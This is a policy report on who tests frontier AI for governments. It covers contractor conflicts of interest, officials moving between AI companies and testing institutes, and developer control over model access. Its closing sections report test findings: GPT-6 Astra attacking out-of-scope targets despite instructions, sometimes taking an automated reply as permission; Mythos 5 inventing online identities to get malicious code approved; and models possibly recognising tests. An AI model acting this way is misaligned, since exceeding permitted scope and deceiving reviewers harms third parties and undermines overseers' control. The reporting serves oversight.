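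*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, listed budgets of €2 million for cyber-attacks and €1.8 million each for weapons and loss of control. That left about €3.5 million for the other three lots.

For each danger, contractors hold workshops with the office to work out how a model could cause harm and set thresholds for judging how serious the risk is. They build tests that only the Commission may use, adapt published ones and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. They also brief officials on new models and incidents. On request, they do more complex work, such as attacking a model's safeguards or running uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The office therefore relies on contractors for both the tests and advice on what counts as dangerous.

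FAR.AI, an American non-profit research organisation, leads the work on weapons, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the AI risk group SaferAI. The three subcontractors include GovAI, a policy research centre, and EquiStamp, an American company that builds and runs tests. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for the work on manipulation.

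Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, leads the sociotechnical work with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. The Irish Times (2026) reported that Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks developments in AI, had a contract on loss of control. It also named METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, among the Commission's contractors. The lead contractors for the work on cyber-attacks, manipulation and the testing software have attracted less attention.

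The same organisations appear repeatedly because few others can do this work. SecureBio already had a contract with CAISI for biological tests when it won the European one, according to SecureBio (2026). Reusing its expertise saves both governments time, but a danger that SecureBio overlooks could go unnoticed in both Washington and Brussels.

Neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis listed its clients or donors when it announced its contract, so the announcements do not show whether they have ties to developers. Such ties can exist without payment. The non-profit where METR began as a project tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, with the company's cooperation. An evaluator that needs such access for its research may hesitate to antagonise the company that grants it. A contractor would have to meet the panel's standard of independence if the Commission appointed it as an independent expert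 under Article 92. But the tender also includes plenty of work, such as setting thresholds, that does not require that appointment.

### The consultants behind the code of practice

The Commission had already faced a complaint about its contractors' interests. Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (July 2024) that outside consultants would manage the drafting of the AI Act's code of practice. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission wrote the text. The French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, supported the process.

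In June 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) sets out their case. Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's tender barred firms with conflicting interests that might harm their work on the contract.

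The groups had a good argument that the Commission should have examined these interests closely. A consultancy that helps clients install Microsoft's AI could lose business if strict rules made that AI more expensive or delayed it. The groups' evidence shows that the firms had a motive, but it doesn't show that either one changed the code. The thirteen experts controlled the drafts, and companies had more direct ways to influence them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quoted a confidential paper in which Meta attacked a draft as "regulatory overreach". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Showing that the consultants influenced the code would require comparing the comments they received with the summaries they gave the experts.

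The Commission denied a related charge that technology companies had more access to the drafting than others. It does not appear to have publicly answered the complaint about the consultants. The campaigners said it had not responded when they first raised the conflict in April, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

The complaint cited a 2020 warning from the Ombudsman about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. The warning apparently came from the case described in Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*, in which the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately considered BlackRock's conflicts of interest. But in 2023 the Ombudsman closed another Corporate Europe Observatory complaint, about a study of merger policy, without further inquiry (European Ombudsman, *How the European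 Commission dealt with concerns about conflict of interests*, 2023).

Technopolis also helped the office prepare the code and now builds tests to help enforce the Act. It knows the rules well, but it may be slow to notice weaknesses in a code it worked on.

### Buying expertise and employing it

The AI Office brought in contractors faster than it hired staff. The Commission opened the tender by early May 2025, and Technopolis held its first project meeting about eight months later, in January 2026. The office's search for a lead scientific adviser took more than twice as long. Appointing the scientific panel took almost a year from the call for applicants.

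The contracts are also cheap. They cost €9.08 million over three years, or roughly $3.6 million a year. That would pay about thirty people at the top salary the office advertised in 2025, before overheads, or about ten at IFP's estimate of what a technical employee costs CAISI, which includes overheads. The office gets specialists in fields as different as virology and manipulation, few of whom it would need full-time. The low price also limits how much work the contractors can do. All six lots together cost less than a seventh of AISI's annual budget.

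Secrecy is harder to maintain when outsiders are involved. A developer that knew the Commission's test questions could train a model to pass them, and each extra organisation that handles the questions makes a leak more likely. A contractor that also works for a developer may have to keep each client's secrets from the other. The Commission can discipline an employee who leaks, but its main remedies against a contractor are to end the contract or sue.

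Most of this outside help is due to end at about the same time. The panel's terms run out in mid-2028, Technopolis finishes at the end of that year and FAR.AI's three years end in early 2029, whereas contract agents can stay longer. The Commission can reappoint panel members, and it has a reserve list of qualified applicants to replace any who leave. It will keep the contractors' tests, but AI agents and their tools change quickly, and the people who know how to update the tests may be working elsewhere by then.

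The office also has to judge whether the work it buys is any good. An official who cannot rerun a test has to take the contractor's word for the result. The panel can advise on testing methods, but its members come from the same small field as the contractors. One member, Adam Gleave, co-founded FAR.AI and would presumably have to stay out of any review of its work. The office's own technology specialists are better placed to check the contractors' work, but those hired through the July 2026 call will arrive at least a year after the contractors started on the tests and thresholds.

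## Moves between AI companies and government: Hogarth, Christiano, Burns and Kelly

The European Commission bars current employees of AI companies from its scientific panel, but Britain and the United States have let people move between such companies and the top posts in their testing bodies. Four of these people ran into different problems. Ian Hogarth owned shares in companies that his institute would examine. Paul Christiano held opinions that some of his future colleagues distrusted. Collin Burns lost his job within days, probably because of where he had worked. Elizabeth Kelly oversaw a testing agreement with Anthropic for the government and later joined the company.

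### Ian Hogarth's shares

In June 2023 the British government chose Hogarth to chair the taskforce that became AISI. He had founded the venture capital fund Plural and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He had invested in several companies that the taskforce would have to deal with. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built large AI models or safety tools for them.

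In September 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords committee on communications, asked how the department was handling Hogarth's conflicts of interest. Its most senior official, Munby (2023), answered that she and Hogarth had gone through his holdings one by one and signed a joint statement. She would not publish the statement because she considered it commercially sensitive.

DSIT later published a summary, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). The department had found that four of his investments fell within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three, along with a stake in Faculty that the department had not required him to sell. He still held shares in Stability AI but arranged not to profit personally from them. DSIT did not explain why he had not sold these. Shares in private companies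 can be hard to sell, and giving up the profit is an alternative.

Hogarth sold at the June 2023 price, whatever the shares were worth on the day he sold them. This is stricter than an ordinary sale, where the seller normally keeps any increase in value up to that day. He therefore had no reason to delay, or to use his new position to make Anthropic more valuable before the sale.

The sale cost him a great deal. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to the New York Times profile of AISI that The Star republished. Before dilution by later investors, every $10,000 of his stake could have become $2.25 million. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" and mentioned that he had a mortgage.

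Hogarth kept his job at Plural. Before a reorganisation that moved the firm's headquarters to Estonia, he and his co-founder each controlled 20% of its British management company, according to City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK*. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope and to have no direct economic interest in them, with an exception for funds in which he was only a passive minority investor. He also agreed to stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies he had invested in, and to keep what he learned as chair from his outside businesses. These commitments depend more on trust than a promise to sell shares does, because outsiders can check a sale much more easily than they can check who spoke at a partners' meeting.

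### Paul Christiano's views

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, appointed Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. He had left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began. To join the government, he stepped down as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose members of the company's board.

Critics of Christiano's appointment seem to have objected mainly to his views rather than to his years at OpenAI. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They associated him with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. They feared that these views would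 damage NIST's objectivity, and they complained that the department had rushed the hire. Other critics pointed to a 2023 podcast in which he put the chance of "doom" soon after the arrival of human-level AI at about 50%.

The objection deserves some weight, because testers' beliefs affect which dangers they test for. Someone who expects a catastrophe may spend little time on discrimination or fraud. But Raimondo hired Christiano to design and run tests for AI abilities that threaten national security, and a person who takes extreme risks seriously is a natural choice for that job.

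He also had an unusually strong technical record. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which companies later used in chatbots. His non-profit's work on GPT-4 had given him experience of testing an unreleased frontier model from outside the company, which hardly anyone had in 2024.

Christiano stayed on after the administration that appointed him left office. In July 2026 Transformer still listed him as head of AI safety and cited him as an example of CAISI's technical strength. The officials who had removed "safety" from the institute's name kept him, which suggests that they valued his skills enough to accept his opinions.

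### Collin Burns's few days and Chris Fall's three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He was gone within a week. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, quotes a department official who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had "decided to move in a different direction". According to the article, Burns was still doing new-hire paperwork when the department picked someone else.

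Other accounts attribute the decision to the White House. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign days after he started the job. Some officials thought this stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk's summary, that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

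The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a new director can start work before the paperwork is finished, and the department could have changed course on White House orders. The department didn't explain the change, and the newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources. Still, several outlets agree that the White House intervened and that Anthropic was part of the reason, and nobody has offered a better explanation.

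Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had earlier accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. But Mitchell noted a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, that same month.

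None of these accounts mentions shares or any other financial conflict of interest. If Burns still owned part of Anthropic, the government could have told him to sell his shares or stay out of tests of the company's models. Removing him altogether looks more like a judgement about political loyalty than an application of ethics rules.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had spent most of his career in government. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), he had held senior posts in naval research and run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He then worked for three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for federal agencies, and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he became director. That record shows no ties to a frontier developer.

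Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but in April a spokesman had described Fall to The Daily Signal as "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks before the resignation, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still did not have one.

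During Fall's three months as director, administration officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. They also had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to the Wall Street Journal. In July the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported. Fall came from outside the AI industry, so there was no reason to suspect him of favouring a former employer, but he could not protect the centre from his superiors.

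### Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic

Kelly moved in the opposite direction. She was an economic policy adviser to President Biden and had worked on his executive order on AI from the beginning, an administration official told TIME. Raimondo made her the institute's first director in February 2024, according to CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Welcomes Elizabeth Kelly as Its First Director* (2024). During her year in charge, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office.

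Kelly is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, which she describes in general terms as making sure AI benefits everyone. *Elizabeth Kelly*, a biography on the website of the conference non-profit Concordia, confirms the role but does not give her start date.

Kelly's move to Anthropic invites suspicion because she had earlier made an agreement with the company, but little else suggests that she favoured it. She reached the same kind of agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and both companies were giving the government access that it had no power to demand. She also had an obvious reason to leave, since a new president with very different views on AI had just taken office. The public could learn more from the date she first discussed a job with Anthropic than from the job itself, but neither side appears to have disclosed that date.

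### Shares and recusal

In the United States, a conflict of interest over shares can be a crime. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code forbids federal employees to work personally and substantially on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a child under 18 or a company with which they are discussing a job. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the offence is wilful.

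Unvested shares and options count as financial interests too. Small holdings are exempt only if the shares trade publicly, and the limit is $15,000 when a matter involves particular companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded when the government chose Christiano and Burns, so a former employee with even a few shares would have had to sell them, obtain a waiver or stay out of work that affected the company.

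Federal employees who sell shares to comply with conflict-of-interest law can ask for a certificate that postpones their capital gains tax, but this doesn't help those who can't find a buyer. Shareholders in a private company often need its permission to sell, so a new CAISI recruit might have to ask a former employer to let them give up their stake in it.

The usual alternative is recusal, which means staying out of a particular case. In a centre with a few dozen staff, a recused researcher can be hard to replace. Someone with Anthropic shares could not test Anthropic's models, even though they probably understand those models better than anyone else on the team. A bad result for OpenAI might also help Anthropic, so government lawyers would have to decide whether that effect was direct enough to bar the researcher from working on OpenAI's models as well.

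Separate ethics rules cover loyalty to a former employer. For a year after leaving a company, federal officials should normally keep out of matters involving it if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency approves. The period is two years if the company made an exceptional payment of more than $10,000 to someone it knew was moving to a government job. Letting unvested shares vest early, outside the company's normal policy, could count as such a payment.

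Under these rules, Burns would probably have needed permission to handle Anthropic's models in his first year, because he had most recently worked there. Christiano had left OpenAI three years earlier, well beyond the limit. His trusteeship was more recent, so the rules might have covered Anthropic in his case, although the trust is legally separate from the company.

British rules leave more to the department. Civil servants must declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, then follow the department's instructions on keeping or selling them. Those instructions can be demanding, as Hogarth's agreement shows, but his was an individual arrangement for a prominent chair. AISI has not published what it asks of researchers who arrive from OpenAI or DeepMind with shares they cannot sell.

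The EU Staff Regulations require the Commission to examine candidates' personal interests before hiring them. Staff may not keep an interest in a company under the Commission's authority if its nature or size might impair their independence. These rules also apply to contract agents. The regulations set no threshold and don't mention unvested shares, so the Commission has to judge each case, and two recruits with similar holdings could get different decisions. The Commission can decide that a small stake is harmless. American law allows this for a stake in a private company only by written waiver.

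All three systems can deal with a conflict of interest like Hogarth's if officials declare what they own and someone follows up. They differ more in how much the public can see. Hogarth's arrangements became public because he was a well-known investor and members of the House of Lords asked about them. The US government keeps the financial reports of most employees below the senior ranks confidential, and the AI Office does not name most of its investigators.

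### Rules for the next job

American law lets former officials join a new employer but restricts what they may do for it, while British and EU officials may need permission to take the job.

| System | Who | Main restriction | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | All former federal employees | No representing others to the government on a specific matter they worked on substantially | Permanent |
| US | All former federal employees | The same, for specific matters under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
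| US | Senior employees | No contacting their former agency to seek official action for others | One year |
| UK | Grade 6 and below | Some jobs need approval | One year |
| UK | The two lower grades of the senior civil service | Some jobs need approval | Two years |
| UK | The most senior officials | Every job needs approval, and permanent secretaries wait at least three months | Two years |
| EU | All officials | They must report new work, which the institution can forbid or limit if it relates to their last three years' duties | Two years |
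| EU | Senior officials | In principle, no lobbying of their former institution on matters they handled | One year |

The British periods come from the UK government's *Business appointment rules for Crown servants guidance* and *Business appointment rules for Crown servants*.

US rules probably bar Kelly permanently from representing Anthropic to the federal government on the testing agreement she oversaw, because it was a specific matter involving a specific company. She could still have run another part of Anthropic's business from her first day. If she had talked to Anthropic about a job while in office, section 208 would have required her to stay out of the institute's dealings with the company. That section does not apply to an official who hopes for an offer but has not yet spoken to anyone.

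Waiting periods address a different danger, that former officials take secrets or contacts with them. The UK government's *Business appointment rules* aim partly to prevent an employer from gaining an improper advantage by hiring someone with sensitive information about its competitors. AISI's testers could bring such information, since a red-team member who leaves for Anthropic may know exactly how OpenAI's unreleased models fail. Yet a tester at grade 6 or below is subject to the rules for only a year after leaving.

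The government can attach conditions to a move instead of refusing it. When Sarah Rayner, a commercial director in the Cabinet Office, left for a job at Parliament in 2025, the UK government told her not to use or disclose privileged information. Such conditions are hard to enforce. A tester who joins a company cannot forget which attacks worked, and an observer would struggle to show that the company's new safeguard came from another company's secrets.

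Officials can instead argue that the information is out of date. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised on the most sensitive moves out of government, told Sunak, the former prime minister who created AISI, that he had last seen privileged material 14 months earlier and that AI had changed a lot since then, but that it was still hard to show that everything he knew was obsolete. Sunak had told the committee that he would not advise Anthropic on specific British policies. Ministers have their own rules, but the same reasoning would apply to a tester, whose knowledge of how the government tests models may stay useful for years even though details about a particular model probably go out of date within months.

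ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025, according to the UK government's *ACOBA's closure* (2025). *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that its former chair, Eric Pickles, had told MPs it was "dead in the water, next to useless". An independent adviser now handles ministers' applications, and the Civil Service Commission advises on those of the most senior officials. The government also asked the commission to recommend ways of strengthening the rules, according to the commission's *Advising on exits*.

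Anthropic's hiring of Matt Clifford in September 2026 showed why they might need it. He became managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. He had also helped to build the taskforce that became AISI. In January 2026 ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed him as vice-chair of AISI's external advisory board, but it used the institute's old name, so the entry may have been out of date.

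The business and science department had approved Clifford's plan to remain ARIA chair alongside his Anthropic job. He would stay out of any ARIA business that could pose a conflict, and he had no part in its commercial discussions with Anthropic, whose products the agency uses under licence. The plan lasted five days before he announced that he would step down, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly.

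Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had called the arrangement itself a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the minister whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked in that committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies.

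Onwurah's question is a good one because recusal works best when a conflict affects only a few decisions. Someone who owns shares in one small supplier can stay out of decisions about its contract, but a person paid to represent a frontier developer to governments has an interest in nearly everything a government does about AI.

### Shared outlook

None of these rules applies to an official who sincerely agrees with the industry, the kind of influence James Kwak described among financial regulators. Christiano had no recent job at OpenAI for an ethics lawyer to examine, and his critics at NIST worried about his beliefs. A government could refuse to hire people because of their beliefs, but it would then need a way to decide which beliefs about AI are neutral.

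Critics disagree about how a shared outlook would bias regulators. The usual fear is that former company researchers will be too lenient with the companies, but NIST's staff feared that Christiano would be too alarmed, and Sacks accused Anthropic of using alarm to get rules that suited it. On Sacks's theory, exaggerated danger leads to expensive regulation that only rich companies can afford, which resembles George Stigler's point about barriers to competitors. People could therefore accuse the same tester of capture for issuing a warning or for withholding one.

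AISI's scientific leaders had similar backgrounds, and the institute's attention to weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control matches the concerns of many safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But ministers, not scientists, took the study of bias out of its remit. In late 2025 the institute also listed national security leaders on its advisory board, so people with different training had a say in what it looked for.

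Publishing test results is a better safeguard than screening people's opinions, because other researchers can then repeat a test and argue about what it left out. In late 2024, while Kelly and Christiano were both at the American institute, it and the UK AISI published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Because both governments had examined the same models, an official who wanted to soften a result would have had to persuade colleagues in the other country to accept the change.

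No public evidence shows that Hogarth, Christiano, Burns or Kelly altered a finding to help a company. Burns was in the post too briefly to have had much chance to do so. For the other three, the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because both institutes have kept some results secret and an official can also help a company by never ordering a test. The best-documented interference with CAISI's findings is the order from administration officials to stop publishing them.

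### Former employees as critics

People who have worked at a company can also be its harshest critics. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. In a public statement, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and gambling with people's lives. He thought many of his former colleagues at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. He said people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed they had to build the technology anyway because nobody else would behave responsibly.

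An outsider could have made the same accusation but could not have described what staff say to each other in private. A public body that employed someone like Coxon would know which questions to ask. Jacob Hilton, one of the two former OpenAI employees on the EU's scientific panel, signed a 2024 open letter calling on AI companies to let their staff raise concerns publicly.

These examples are limited evidence, because people who resign in protest attract more attention than people who leave on good terms. A researcher who moves to government for two years and hopes to go back is unlikely to behave like Coxon. Former employees may also judge a company harshly on the issue that made them leave but trust it too much on everything else.

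Some recruits from AI companies may not be free to criticise their former employers. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to disparage it or risk losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the promise. Ordinary questions about share ownership would not necessarily have revealed such an agreement, so a government that recruits from a developer would have to ask to see the exit contract.

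## Claude Mythos Preview: testing that depends on the developer's consent

Former company researchers can tell a government what to look for in a new AI model, but only the developer can provide access to it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it considered the model too good at finding security flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of vetted organisations, mostly American companies, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Governments that wanted to know how dangerous the model was had to ask Anthropic for access.

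### Who could test it

AISI received Claude Mythos Preview almost immediately and published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. The New York Times reported in May that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing.

CAISI's role is less clear. It does not appear to have published an evaluation of Mythos Preview. According to Transformer, CAISI's then director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and his staff seem to have tested a later Mythos model shortly before the US government restricted it in June.

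The European Commission had the most trouble getting access. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that it had been trying for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco and ask in person. But according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, one person familiar with the plans thought any access would probably need the American government's approval. By contrast, OpenAI shared a cybersecurity model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office and with European businesses and governments that month.

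In late May Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Months of negotiation over the type and scope of access followed, complicated by the American restrictions. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had still not led to access. By 10 September ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). None of these accounts describes the AI Office testing any version of Mythos.

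| Model | AISI | CAISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | tested it and published results | role unclear | no access in the first months |
| Mythos 5 | tested it | appears to have tested it | ENISA, by September 2026 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | no access before release | unclear, but similar American bodies had access | ENISA had no access |

### What AISI found

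AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, called capture the flag, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each of those tasks tests a single skill, whereas a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The testers ran Mythos Preview ten times, allowing it up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt. It finished three times, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged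 16.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 60%. The average number of steps is more informative because it also uses the failed attempts.

The range was also easier than many real networks because it had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

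The AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better, finishing the first range in six of ten attempts and the second, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Luck could partly explain the rise from three to six on the first range, but is less likely to explain the first completions of "Cooling Tower". AISI noted that a model can improve significantly between releases, so a developer that sends an early checkpoint for testing may be running a stronger one by the time the public reads the results.

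### What the testers did not get

AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their best models, according to the New York Times. This makes test results harder to interpret. If the training data included exercises similar to AISI's, a high score may partly reflect practice. If the model learned to recognise tests during training, it may behave well in the test but not in ordinary use. AISI studies whether models can tell when they are being tested, but without the training records it has to infer this from their behaviour.

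The published evaluation covered only cyber-attacks. AISI also tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons, but it keeps much of its research private. Readers can't tell whether it tested Mythos Preview for those dangers, or what it found if it did.

AISI also left out the terms on which Anthropic supplied the model. It did not say who chose the checkpoint and the length of the testing, or whether Anthropic read the findings before publication. These omissions don't cast doubt on the scores, but readers need to know whether a company can ask for changes to the findings in order to judge AISI's independence.

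### Who sets the terms

AISI and CAISI obtain models through voluntary agreements. Some are memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do and usually create no legal duty. AISI advertises a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind on its home page, and AISI and CAISI have one with each other for sharing research and model testing. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website in May 2026 without explanation, so the public now has less information about how CAISI gets its models.

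The developer decides whether and when to hand over a model, and how much of it a tester can examine. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. These programs detect and block dangerous activity, so with them running AISI could not have measured what the model would attempt on its own.

AISI publishes reports in its own name, but a company's release schedule can determine how useful they are. AISI tested Astra before OpenAI released it in early September, but did not publish its full report on the model's behaviour until 28 September. Early customers had to decide whether to trust Astra without that report. AISI may have needed the time to check its results, and it may have warned OpenAI and the government privately.

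Developers can also stop cooperating. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested Astra.

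ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1 either, and AISI wrote in September that no organisation outside the United States had it. This suggests a general restriction on foreign access rather than a punishment for AISI's report that summer that Mythos 5 had taken actions nobody had approved during a test. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American technology companies, according to ITPro.

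### When Washington objected

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The technology journalist Ross Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Politico then reported a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. It had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model. But AISI had tested Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so either the policy was newer than the official claimed or American officials had already finished reviewing Astra.

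Accounts differ on whether this was a request or an order. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes it as a request, while NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the policy required White House approval. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic, since the same government had restricted exports of its models in June.

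The Trump administration reversed its position by 12 October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. If the companies had complied in September, AISI had already lost its chance to test the three models before release. The episode also showed that AISI depends on more than the developers' consent, because the American government can discourage OpenAI or Anthropic from sharing a model, or forbid it.

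### Evidence of independence

Despite this dependence, AISI has published findings that a developer would hardly welcome. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on whether the model would stay within the limits of a cybersecurity test. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole setting, so Astra could not harm real people.

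*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack, against targets outside the test's scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which targets were allowed, Astra still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval.

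AISI said the test's main weakness was that the model may have known it was in a simulation. A model that knows this may attack more freely, or may behave better because it suspects it is being watched. AISI thought Astra might try the same kind of attack outside a simulation. It also noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards, which AISI had switched off, are designed to block such attacks.

The Astra report is better evidence of AISI's independence than the evaluation of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and AISI's results supported that claim. A company can benefit when a government confirms that its product is powerful, even alarmingly so. OpenAI gains much less from a government report that its best model ignores instructions more often than its predecessors did.

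AISI also published an investigation of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in October, after losing access to the next version. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 had invented online identities to get malicious code approved. AISI had already reported on the incident itself, and the October investigation examined how the model's failure to respect its limits had contributed to it (AISI, 2026). Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. Publishing required AISI to reveal failings in its own test environment as well as in Anthropic's model.

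OpenAI continued to cooperate after the Astra report. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The tests included a newer model and were again run with safeguards switched off. AISI tested both Astra models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with better defences than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted route in. Both reached the goal in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

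AISI disclosed two limitations of the test. The network had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A typical successful run cost $168 with the newer model and $429 with the older one, both less than a day's pay at AISI's top salary. Building the range took far more work, but once it existed, AISI needed OpenAI's permission more than money to run the test.

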